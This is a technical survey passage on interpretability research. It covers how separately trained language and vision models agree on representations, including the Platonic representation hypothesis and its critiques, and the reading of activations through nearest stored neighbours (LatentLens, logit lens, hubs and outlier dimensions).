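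Cammarata describes how a neuron that detects particular wording can extend to its meaning during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and presents it as the source of most of the remaining cases where a neuron mixes jobs. In Qwen3-32B, about 7% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative side) had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. These estimates are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the count includes.

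The evidence from image networks is more direct because Cammarata changed the networks. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. With later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. The original neurons therefore didn't mix features because the network lacked room.

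Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had one main function, though some had several. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

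These shares affect comparisons between model sizes. If two texts each used a random set of neurons of this size, their expected intersection over union would be about 0.23 in the smallest model and 0.12 in the largest. Chance overlap would fall with model size, so a raw score that stayed the same across sizes could hide an increase in meaningful sharing.

Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that models compress features in the residual stream, where they need the space more, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If so, unrelated features could still overlap in the whole activations that many similarity studies compare, even though they don't overlap in the neurons.

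### Experiments that are still missing

The effect of training text has the best experimental support, because Blum and colleagues changed the text and the amount of sharing changed with it. Zhao and colleagues varied width and depth, and Prieto and colleagues varied width and weight decay, but all of these networks were tiny and learned artificial tasks or simple word lists. The neuron findings for language models come from models that were already trained, so they can't show whether a different size or training text would have produced more mixing.

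None of these studies tested the full economy argument. A direct test would involve training language models of several sizes on the same concepts and varying the number of facts about each concept. If saving capacity drives sharing, a common code should appear once there are enough facts for sharing to save more capacity than the conversion uses, and the smallest models that can learn the conversion should rely on it most. If similar continuations are the main cause, sharing should depend more on how often the languages or phrasings lead to the same next words, even in models with room to store everything separately.

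## Whether separately trained models agree on which inputs are similar

Accidental overlaps in features should mostly change from one training run to another, so agreement between separately trained models is evidence that the overlaps are not accidental. Researchers test for agreement by comparing relations between inputs, such as which other inputs lie nearest to a given one. They can't compare activations entry by entry because each model has its own axes and often its own number of dimensions. Models agree on nearest neighbours far more often than chance predicts. Text and image models, however, agree mostly on broad categories, and much less on distances than on neighbours.

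### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality as they grow, regardless of their design or the kind of data they learn from. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, pictures and texts are shadows of the same events, and a model that learns enough from either should recover the same structure behind them.

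Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect separately trained models to agree. First, fewer representations work for a model that has to perform many tasks than for one that performs few. Second, if a best representation exists, larger models are more likely to come close to it. Third, deep networks tend to find simple solutions among those that fit the data. They expect this tendency to grow with size, which would keep large models from using their extra capacity for peculiar solutions. Agreement between models is different from the sharing of features within one model as it grows.

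They also derived the result for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description. Some training methods teach a model to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. At its optimum, such a model gives two observations a and b vectors whose dot product is, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur close together. In the idealised world these probabilities are the same for pictures and descriptions, so both kinds of model would arrive at the same similarities. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and Huh and colleagues accept that the proof does not cover such cases.

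They measured agreement with a mutual nearest-neighbour score. Suppose that two models each rank a collection of sentences by similarity to "The bank approved the loan", with these results:

| Rank | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lender granted the credit | She applied for a mortgage |
| 2 | Interest rates rose again | The committee approved the plan |
| 3 | She applied for a mortgage | The lender granted the credit |

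Two of the three sentences are on both lists, so the score for this input is 2/3. Neither the order within a list nor the distances matter. For n inputs and lists of length k, the overall score is the average

(1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

where N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two lists for input i. Unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average.

The main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. Image models received the pictures, and language models received the captions. For each picture and its caption, the test compared the image model's list of ten nearest neighbours with the language model's list. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with the image models, but the score reached only 0.16, meaning that the two lists shared an average of 1.6 of their ten items, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap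 was noise or a real difference.

*Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, by Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, reported a similar result in the same year. They rotated image models' vectors for concepts onto language models' vectors for words, using some concepts to find the rotation and others to test it. In the best case, the right word was among the 100 nearest of 79,059 candidates for 64% of the test concepts. A baseline using only word length and frequency scored less than 1%. Li and colleagues argue that the two kinds of model have only the world in common. This argument is less convincing for their best image model, which was trained to sort pictures into categories that people had chosen and named. Image models trained without such labels did worse, but still far better than the baseline.

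### Correcting for width and depth

Some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) traced this to width and depth in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

Width affects scores such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of similarity between models. For each model, CKA subtracts the average activation, then makes a table of the dot products between every pair of inputs' activations. The score is the cosine similarity of the two tables. In high dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles, so the largest entries in each table are the dot products of inputs with themselves, and two unrelated tables look alike. For n independent random vectors with d entries each, CKA is roughly d/(d + n), or 0.8 for 1,024 inputs and 4,096 dimensions. The effect is smaller for real activations, which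 vary mostly along fewer directions, but it still grows with width. The chance level of the mutual nearest-neighbour score, k/(n − 1), does not depend on width.

Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. That means 144 comparisons for two 12-layer models and 1,600 for two 40-layer models. The highest of 1,600 chance results will usually be higher than the highest of 144, so greater depth can raise the reported match by chance alone.

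Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by random permutation:

1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, s.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each caption now belongs to a random picture. Use the same shuffle for all its layers.
3. Repeat the whole calculation on the shuffled data, including the choice of the best pair of layers.
4. Do this many times, for example 200, and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the results exceed, with s counted among them.
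5. Calculate the calibrated score, max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)).

A raw score of 0.80 with a threshold of 0.75 falls to a calibrated score of 0.20, while a raw score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 falls only to 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of language and image models, using the same 1,024 pictures and captions. CKA's correlation with the language models' performance fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the mutual nearest-neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no agreement after calibration. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things.

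### Enlarging the pool of candidates

With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, an input's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. Two models can then agree because neither has a better option. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by adding candidates. They kept the original 1,024 items as queries and searched for neighbours in pools of up to 15 million:

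| Pool | Agreement on the ten nearest | Agreement on the single nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

In a small pool, the nearest item to a photograph of a car might be the same for both models because the pool contains only one other car. In a large pool, the image model's nearest item can be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption that names the same make of car. Both are good matches, but they are different items. More detailed captions raised the scores, but the scores still fell as the pool grew.

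Agreement stayed stable when the neighbour lists grew with the pool, always holding the nearest 1% of candidates. In a pool of 15 million, that is 150,000 items, so the comparison tests agreement on broad categories. The earlier results used ten neighbours from a pool of 1,024, which is also about 1%. Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that those results also showed agreement on broad categories, and that the same is true of the neighbourhood agreement that remained after calibration by Gröger and colleagues.

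Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continue the original trend, in which better language models agreed more with image models. Newer models that scored higher on tests of knowledge and reasoning did not agree more with image models. The trend partly continued when the researchers ranked the models by how well they predicted text or completed everyday scenarios.

Given the same captions, OpenLlama models with 3 and 13 billion parameters agreed on the single nearest neighbour 59 to 62% of the time, from the smallest pool up to one million candidates. In another test, Koepke and colleagues gave six language models from several families detailed captions of pictures from the same category. The models' rankings of the distances between these captions correlated at 0.94 to 0.98.

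This high agreement does not show that the models represent meaning, because they received identical words. Two models that compared captions only by vocabulary would agree perfectly. Agreement between a model given pictures and a model given captions is better evidence of shared content, because pictures and captions have no wording in common, but this agreement is much weaker. Its weakness on fine detail doesn't show that language models represent mostly wording, since a picture and its caption contain different information.

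### Which inputs are related and how far apart they are

Neighbour lists and CKA differ in two ways. A neighbour list is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA covers the whole collection and depends on numerical similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these differences with a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores distances. For each model, the measure joins all n inputs into a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of n − 1 links that connects them all with the smallest total length. The score is the proportion of links that the two models' trees share.

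After calibration, all 204 pairs of language and image models shared more links than chance would explain, and more capable models generally agreed more. You et al. conclude that models agree on which inputs are related at both global and local scales. Across the pairs, the new score had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the mutual nearest-neighbour score.

The high correlation is partly expected, because a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. One link can do this for at most two inputs, so at least half the tree consists of nearest-neighbour links, which makes the global measure partly local. The test also used the same 1,024 pictures and captions, so it can't show whether the agreement would hold in a larger pool.

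To add distances, You and colleagues gave each shared neighbour or link a weight:

w = exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ)

D_A and D_B are its lengths in the two models, each relative to the typical size of that model's distances, and here τ sets how strict the comparison is. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and almost zero for τ = 0.01. The average scores, as a share of the score without weights, were:

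| Strictness τ | Neighbours | Tree links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 35% |
| 0.01 | 6% | 5% |

Stricter weights necessarily lower the scores, so the fall alone is weak evidence. The advantage of more capable models also shrank as the comparison became stricter, which is more informative. Whether a measure uses distances therefore matters more than whether it is local or global. Local and global measures did differ at the strictest setting (τ = 0.0001), where 90% of model pairs still agreed more than chance on neighbours, compared with 40% on tree links.

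### Matching features across models

Two models with different features could still happen to rank neighbours similarly. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared the features themselves in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*. They ran two models with the same tokenizer on the same text and paired each SAE feature in one with the feature in the other whose activation correlated most strongly with it. Then they tested whether the decoder vectors of the paired features were arranged similarly in both models.

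Lan and colleagues used two scores to compare how features are arranged in the two models. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) keeps the main directions in each set of feature vectors, then finds the combinations of them that correlate most strongly across the paired features. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) ranks the distances between features within each model and compares the two rankings. As a baseline, they paired features at random.

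Researchers tested several pairs of models, including Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters and two generations of Gemma with 2 billion. For almost all pairs of layers after the first, SVCCA scores were well above the baseline. RSA scores were often above it too, but were much lower than the SVCCA scores.

These scores cover only selected features from each dictionary. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, and kept only pairs whose strongest examples had at least one token in common. This filtering raised the scores considerably. Requiring a shared token also favours features for particular words, so the matches are weak evidence that models share features for meaning regardless of wording. Lan and colleagues add that different SAEs do not consistently find the same features, so a missing match may be due to the SAEs rather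 than the models.

Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) used the same method in *Semantic Convergence* to compare Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The best match was between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one, with an SVCCA score of 0.73. Early layers scored about 0.35, and random pairings scored less than 0.04. The highest RSA score was only 0.22. The gap between the SVCCA and RSA scores fits the results for whole activations, because SVCCA allows a model's directions to be stretched and recombined, while RSA requires the distances to have a similar order.

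Agreement also varied by topic. For features related to nature or people, SVCCA was 0.63, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs. For features related to countries or people, it was 0.03, below the shuffled result of 0.13. Son and colleagues suggest that the models do not group countries with people, but the two tests used different layers of the larger model, so the topics may not fully explain the difference in scores.

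### Models that each learned one language

Models trained on different languages are a stricter test because they share no training text or vocabulary. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* used Goldfish, a family of small models each trained on a single language. The main comparison used models with 125 million parameters in nine languages. At the last layer, the average CKA was 0.78 for translated sentences and 0.17 when the sentences in one language were shuffled. For five larger single-language models from different developers, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the corresponding figures were 0.71 and 0.18.

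Agreement was higher between languages with similar grammar. English and German scored 0.82, while Chinese and Arabic scored 0.64. The arrangement therefore depends on the form of a language as well as the content. A sentence and its translation also tend to have similar lengths and contain the same numbers and names. Shuffling removes these similarities along with the match in meaning, so they could account for some of the gap between the matched and shuffled scores.

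The researchers then looked for a single rotation, with reflections allowed, to map one model's activations onto another's. Such a map preserves all distances and angles between sentences, so it can work only if the two models already arrange the sentences in much the same way. They fitted it on about 4,000 translated sentences and tested it on about 1,000 others. For 88.7% of the test sentences, the rotated activation was closer to the correct translation than to any other test sentence, compared with 0.2% without rotation. Adding the other 4,000 sentences as candidates lowered this to 77.5%. Koepke and colleagues observed a similar but larger drop. A more flexible linear map reproduced the activations more accurately but found the right translation less often.

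The rotated activations also affected the other model's predictions. The researchers gave the English model the text "The capital of France is", copied its activation at "France" and rotated it. They then replaced the German model's activation for another country with the rotated one, and did this at every layer from a chosen one onwards. In 85% of cases, the German model then gave a higher probability to the English model's answer, here "Paris". Across five target languages, the figure was 66 to 85%, compared with 76 to 98% for activations from the target model itself and about 50% for random ones.

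The paper describes this as flipping the prediction, but its measure counts any rise in the probability of the new answer, even if "Paris" does not become the most likely word. The researchers also chose the starting layer separately for each language to get good results, which probably raises the figures somewhat.

Without the rotation, success fell below 50%. *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?*, which also used Goldfish models, reports that activations steered the other model in the right direction without a learned map. These results conflict. The need for a rotation is easier to explain, because nothing makes separately trained models use the same axes.

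It is not yet known whether such models also have matching SAE features. In *Linguistic Universals*, Zhou and Salhan (2025) proposed matching these features across Goldfish models but reported no results.

The Goldfish results show that texts in different languages are enough to produce similar arrangements, even when no model is trained on both. A model that learns both languages could then align the two arrangements with one rotation for the whole language, which is much simpler than matching words one at a time. But like the linear maps between languages described earlier, even a perfect rotation does not show that a bilingual model would share features, because the two arrangements could occupy separate dimensions.

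### Agreeing on the question but not on the answer

Separately trained models can represent a question similarly and still answer it differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They divided each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the answer would be right. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it.

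The high CKA should be compared with what chance would produce, because most of these models have more dimensions than there were problems, and this can make CKA high by chance. In a separate check, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones only 0.612. The five problems that all the models solved gave 0.912, but this isn't evidence of agreement, because even unrelated vectors can score that high with only five inputs. The drop between the earlier and later layers is harder to attribute to width, since neither the models' widths nor the number of problems changed. The drop fits the earlier finding that late layers increasingly reflect the words a model is about to produce.

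Agreement between models also doesn't establish what a shared feature represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises this as an objection to the Platonic hypothesis, using what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose two models each have a feature that is active on texts about medicine and on any text containing the word "doctor", including one about a doctor of philosophy. The feature could represent medicine, the word, or either of the two. Even perfect agreement between the models is equally consistent with all three readings, though it makes it unlikely that the feature is an accident of one training run. Choosing between the readings requires inputs that separate wording from meaning, such as a medical text without the word "doctor".

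## Reading an activation through its nearest stored neighbours

If related inputs produce similar activations, researchers can describe an unfamiliar activation by finding the most similar vectors in a stored set whose meanings they already know. The description depends on which vectors they have stored, and a meaningless match can score as highly as a good one.

Much of the evidence comes from vision-language models, language models that also accept images. A vision encoder divides the image into patches and computes a vector for each. A small network called a connector then converts these vectors into visual tokens, which enter the language model alongside the text. Visual tokens are useful for testing a nearest-neighbour lookup because most patches contain no words, and anyone can check a label against the picture.

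### The lookup and its reference vectors

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, describe a general procedure that covers several existing methods:

1. Choose reference vectors r₁, r₂, …, each with a label, such as a word or sentence.
2. Calculate a similarity score sⱼ = f(h, rⱼ) between the activation h and each reference vector.
3. Keep the k references with the highest scores.
4. Read their labels as a description of h.

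The methods differ mainly in their reference vectors:

| Method | Reference vectors | Score | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingLens | the input vector of every token in the vocabulary | cosine similarity | tokens |
| Logit lens | the output vector of every token in the vocabulary | dot product | tokens |
| LatentLens | activations of tokens in real sentences | cosine similarity | tokens in their sentences |

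Researchers can also search the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder in this way, which the next section covers.

The logit lens fits this scheme because it applies the model's final output step, which rescales the activation and takes its dot product with every token's output vector. The tokens with the largest dot products are the most probable, and they are the nearest references.

Output vectors are used to predict the next token, which is not always what a researcher wants to know. Krojer and colleagues gave a model an image with the word "couch" written in it. At that word, LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned continuations such as "es" and "potato".

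The logit lens also works badly on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) found that it gave no plausible predictions for BLOOM or GPT-Neo. One difficulty is that a model may represent the same feature differently at different layers, while the output vectors stay the same. The meaningless symbols that Wu and colleagues found in BLOOM's middle layers may therefore come from the lens rather than the model.

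Input vectors suit the early layers better. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) use the same lookup as EmbeddingLens under the name EmbedLens. For photographs with labelled objects, they checked whether each label was among the five input vectors nearest to any visual token. The lookup found more of the labels than the logit lens did in the early and middle layers of several models.

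### An index of real sentences

Input and output vectors represent single tokens out of context. LatentLens instead compares an activation with other activations from the same language model, where a token's activation also reflects the words before it.

Krojer and colleagues built the index from about 2.99 million captions in Visual Genome, a collection of images in which people described individual regions. They ran every caption through the language model and stored activations from eight layers: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and two near the end. To save space, they kept at most 20 randomly chosen activations for each vocabulary token at each layer. The captions contained 26,862 different tokens, so each layer had at most about 540,000 stored activations. The index took around 13 hours to build and takes up 26 gigabytes.

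To read a visual token, they calculate its cosine similarity with every stored activation from every layer, then return the closest matches with their captions. In one of their examples, the match is "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". The stored activation for "clocks" can reflect the earlier words "stone", "tower" and "gold", but not any words that come after it in a caption. If the match is only part of a word, the caption supplies the rest, as when "b", "elf" and "ry" form "belfry".

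For a patch showing a church tower, LatentLens returned fitting captions at every layer, such as "large tower with clocks", while the logit lens gave recognisable words only at a late layer. Krojer and colleagues checked 50 successful readings by hand. Including the words before the matched word gave a better reading than the matched word alone in 64% of cases, made no difference in 28% and was misleading in 8%.

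Other indexes keep less context. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) applies the method to speech, but averages all of a word's activations at each layer, so a word like "bank" has a single vector per layer for all its senses.

### How many readings make sense

Krojer and colleagues tested 15 vision-language models. They built nine by pairing three language models with three vision encoders and training only the connector. The other six were existing models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model and layer tested, they looked up 100 patches from different images.

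GPT-5 judged the results from the image, with a box around the patch and the eight patches around it, and the five nearest words. It did not receive the words' captions because including them had made its judgements less consistent. It counted a visual token as interpretable if at least one word named something in the box, expressed a related idea or named something elsewhere in the image.

The researchers judged 1,020 cases themselves, and GPT-5 agreed with their majority verdict in 84.4%. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance:

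κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.68, which implies chance agreement of about 51%. The judge therefore matched the researchers' verdicts much more often than expected by chance, but disagreed with them in about one case in six.

Averaged over all models and layers, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with EmbeddingLens and 24% with the logit lens. Results for the other two methods varied much more between models than those for LatentLens. With EmbeddingLens, 34 to 62% of visual tokens were interpretable from the input layer onwards in the models built on OLMo-7B, but the share stayed below 20% in those built on Qwen2-7B. With the logit lens, the share stayed below 25% in the early layers of all nine specially trained models, then reached 60 to 80% in the late layers of the OLMo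 models.

Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens uses a learned correction for each layer before applying the output vectors. In four of the specially trained models, it still made only 6 to 25% of visual tokens interpretable, compared with 7 to 34% for the ordinary logit lens and 62 to 77% for LatentLens.

Early visual tokens contain information about words despite the low scores for output vectors, but the model has to transform that information before the output vectors can match it. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) identified the attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that a model uses to read words in pictures. They added up the matrices that these heads apply to an activation, multiplied the activation by the total, and applied the logit lens to the result. This produced readable words from the first layer on. In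 three of the four models they tested, the judge scored this method about as highly as LatentLens.

The criterion is lenient, since one suitable word out of five is enough, and it can refer to any part of the image. In one control experiment, Krojer and colleagues trained a connector only to classify an object as being at the top or bottom of the picture. The judge still rated about 38% of visual tokens interpretable, because of a few generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside". When the same pair of models was trained on captions, the figure was 72%. The gap between the two figures is better evidence of specific content than the 72% alone. A further check would be to give the judge the neighbours of a patch from a different image.

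Generic words might also explain how LatentLens can find a label for tokens that carry little information. Fan and colleagues estimate that only about 60% of visual tokens contain anything specific to their image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which both groups studied, LatentLens made a similar proportion interpretable, but the two sets of tokens may differ.

Single neighbours are less reliable than the group. When Krojer and colleagues retrained a connector from a different random start, only 2.5 of the five nearest tokens stayed the same on average, although the new ones had similar meanings.

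### Early visual tokens and middle-layer text

LatentLens searches all stored layers together, so it also shows which layer of text a visual token resembles most. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens entering the model were closest to text from much later layers. In OLMo-7B with the SigLIP vision encoder, most of these tokens' nearest neighbours came from layer 8. From about that layer on, visual tokens were closest to text at their own depth. In all six existing models, visual tokens at the input were likewise closest to text from later layers.

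A text token's activation changes quickly as it picks up context. By layer 4, its cosine similarity to its own input vector had often fallen below 0.4. In the specially trained models, this similarity often stayed above 0.8 for visual tokens until the middle layers. The vision encoder has already combined information from different parts of the image, so the early layers have less to add. In support of this, Fan and colleagues found that the vector lengths of informative visual tokens were closest to those of middle-layer activations, and that feeding the tokens directly into the middle layers was sufficient.

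The jump suggests that visual tokens resemble text in meaning more than in word form, since texts with the same meaning become more alike in the middle layers. A picture of a tower has no spelling, so its tokens should resemble text representations from those layers more than from the early ones. The three nearest captions to one patch also varied in wording, describing a framed pencil sketch, a pencil-sketched artwork and a framed drawing.

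Part of the pattern could have another cause. In Qwen2-7B with SigLIP, the nearest text always came from layer 16, regardless of which layer the visual token came from. Activations from layer 16 might be more similar to visual tokens in general. Krojer and colleagues checked whether a few large dimensions caused this and found no systematic evidence, but a shared component spread over many dimensions could have the same effect.

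The result also doesn't directly apply to text. Ait Hou and Hwa found that two uses of the same word were more similar on average than two words with the same sense. In an index of sentences, many of the nearest neighbours of an activation for "bank" may be other uses of "bank", whether or not they concern money. Removing the query's words from the index would make the remaining neighbours better evidence of meaning.

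### What the index can name

A smaller index worked almost as well. Krojer and colleagues kept random parts of it and averaged the results over three models and four layers:

| Share of the index kept | Visual tokens judged interpretable |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58.4% |
| 1% | 67.3% |
| 10% | 72.5% |
| 100% | 71.6% |

At 1%, the index took only about 250 megabytes. But the judge checked only whether a word was related to the picture, so the test could not measure how precise the descriptions were. Koepke and colleagues' results with larger pools suggest that precision is harder to achieve, because text and image models still matched on broad categories but rarely on the single nearest item.

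The content of the captions matters as well as their number. Visual Genome is mostly about objects, and nouns made up 45 to 50% of the neighbours. Krojer and colleagues warn that the index may describe specialised scientific images or non-Western settings poorly. Picture captions would also be poor labels for abstract properties of text, such as irony.

The word closest to a visual token can depend partly on which captions the index contains. For 20 visual tokens, Krojer and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the nearest captions over several rounds and kept the versions with the highest cosine similarity to the token. Similarity rose for 17 tokens, and the average increase over all 20 was 0.017. For seven tokens, a different word became the closest match. In one case, "meats" replaced "beef", which had come from a caption about a sign.

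A lookup also returns k labels even when nothing in the reference set fits. Fan and colleagues found two groups of visual tokens that hardly changed from one image to another. The nearest input vector was "igh" for one group and "jav" for the other. Removing both groups from LLaVA-1.5-7B changed its average score on standard tests only from 52.7 to 52.8. The labels helped identify these tokens in different images but did not describe what the images showed.

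### Hubs

Some stored vectors are close to almost every query. The k-occurrence of a stored vector x, written N_k(x), is the number of queries that have x among their k nearest neighbours. A hub is a vector whose k-occurrence is far above the average.

Hubs, which are points that are the nearest neighbours of many others, are common in spaces with many dimensions. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) illustrates why with random points. In three dimensions, the distances between points vary widely. In 300 dimensions, none of the 10,000 distances plotted was below 20, and most were around 25. When all distances are nearly equal, a point slightly closer to the centre than the rest can be a hub without being similar to any of the points near it.

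Nielsen and colleagues looked for hubs in five language models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared final-layer activations at the last token of each text in collections of 50,000 short texts. Hubs appeared among the neighbours of texts with different meanings. When the researchers compared the output vectors with one another, the main hubs were mostly junk, such as long runs of spaces in Pythia. Scaling vectors to the same length, which gives the same ranking as cosine similarity, did not generally remove the hubs.

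Predictions have a different kind of hub. In every model, at least one token was among the ten most likely continuations for more than 10,000 of the 50,000 texts. These hubs were common tokens such as "the" and the comma, and they were often sensible guesses. On one collection, Pythia's top prediction was right 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% when it was not. The logit lens uses the same comparison, so it can return these tokens because they are plausible continuations, even though they reveal little about a text's topic.

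LatentLens originally did worst on Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, where it made only 33 to 35% of visual tokens interpretable, and its score also dropped at some layers of Qwen2-VL-7B. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced these low scores to hubs, a few stored activations that were the nearest neighbours of most visual tokens regardless of the image.

A component common to all visual tokens can produce this effect. Suppose that each visual activation is h = m + e, where m is the same for every patch and e is specific to one. Its dot product with a reference r is

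h · r = m · r + e · r

If m is much longer than e, a reference that points along m can win for every patch.

In a two-dimensional example, a cat patch is (10, 1) and a tower patch is (10, −1). The stored vectors are (2, 3) for "cat", (2, −3) for "tower" and (4, 0) for a blank space. The cat patch has a cosine similarity of 0.63 with "cat" and 0.995 with the blank. The tower patch is also closest to the blank. Subtracting the patches' average, (10, 0), from each patch and the stored vectors' average, (2.67, 0), from each stored vector changes the cat patch's similarity to 0.98 with "cat" and 0 with the blank.

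Krojer and colleagues also adjusted the spread of each dimension:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of dimension i, calculated separately for visual tokens and text on held-out inputs. With this rescaling, about 50 to 80% of visual tokens were interpretable at every layer of the three models. The 68% average for all 15 models was measured before the rescaling was added, so it probably understates the share of visual tokens the method can interpret.

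Feucht and colleagues had also noticed the problem in September 2026. In the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, some nearest neighbours were blank spaces with high cosine similarities, so they retrieved 32 neighbours and kept the five nearest that were not blank. This filtering removes useless labels but doesn't correct the ranking of the others. In LLaVA-NeXT-34B, their method scored an average of 40.5 percentage points higher than LatentLens. They made that comparison before the rescaling, so hubs may account for much of the advantage.

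### A few very large dimensions

Cosine similarity can also be high because of a single dimension. Let two vectors both have an entry of size C, and call their remaining entries u and v. Their similarity is

(C² + u · v) / (√(C² + |u|²) √(C² + |v|²))

which approaches 1 as C grows, whatever u and v contain. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) uses a similar argument to explain why certain image tokens look almost identical in different images.

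The size of the problem depends on the model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activation values of up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. If two vectors shared one such entry and had 4,095 unrelated entries of about size 1, their cosine similarity would be about 0.9999 with a shared entry of 8,000 and 0.28 with one of 40.

In real models, this can make a similarity score useless. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after averaging the activations of all tokens, almost any pair of words, even a random one, had a cosine similarity of about 1.000. The activation at the first position dominated the average, so the researchers had to exclude it. The start marker that may have contributed to Rizwan and colleagues' mid-depth valley could have a similar effect. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*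 (2026) found that single dimensions in Gemma-3-4B and 12B substantially inflated the similarity between languages, and set those dimensions to zero before comparing vectors.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, proposed the same rescaling of each dimension that Krojer and colleagues later used for hubs. They also suggested comparing the ranks of the entries instead of their values, so that an entry of 8,000 counts no more than any other largest entry. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) found that rank-based measures, and measures that add up absolute differences instead of squared ones, beat cosine similarity for models whose vectors are crowded together.

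A large dimension may still matter to the model, and removing such dimensions from BERT made it perform worse. Rescaling changes only the researcher's comparison, so later layers may still treat two activations alike even if their similarity is low after rescaling. A convincing neighbour also does not show that the model uses the property that the neighbour suggests, and Krojer and colleagues did not test this.

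### Comparing neighbours with word associations

Even without hubs, the nearest stored words may not be the ones a person would call most closely related. In the closest available test, *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compares models' activations with their own word associations, using eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and 5,000 common English nouns.

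In the forced-choice task, a model received a cue word and 16 candidates and chose the two most closely related to the cue. For "dog", it might choose "cat" and "leash". Each cue appeared in 313 trials, which together included each of the other nouns once as a candidate. In the free-association task, the model produced five words for each cue, and the researchers repeated this 126 times.

For each task, they counted how often each cue led to each response and gave less weight to responses that were common across all cues. Two cues were neighbours if their response patterns had a high cosine similarity. "Dog" and "wolf" could be neighbours because they led to many of the same responses, even if the model never chose one in response to the other.

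The researchers subtracted the average activation before comparing activations. They then used the same kind of neighbour overlap as Huh and colleagues, here the share of a word's k nearest words by activation that were also among its k nearest by another measure. The averages were:

| Compared with | k = 5 | k = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| the model's forced choices | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| FastText, an older set of word vectors | 0.15 | 0.21 |
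| activations of the other seven models | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| chance | 0.001 | 0.04 |

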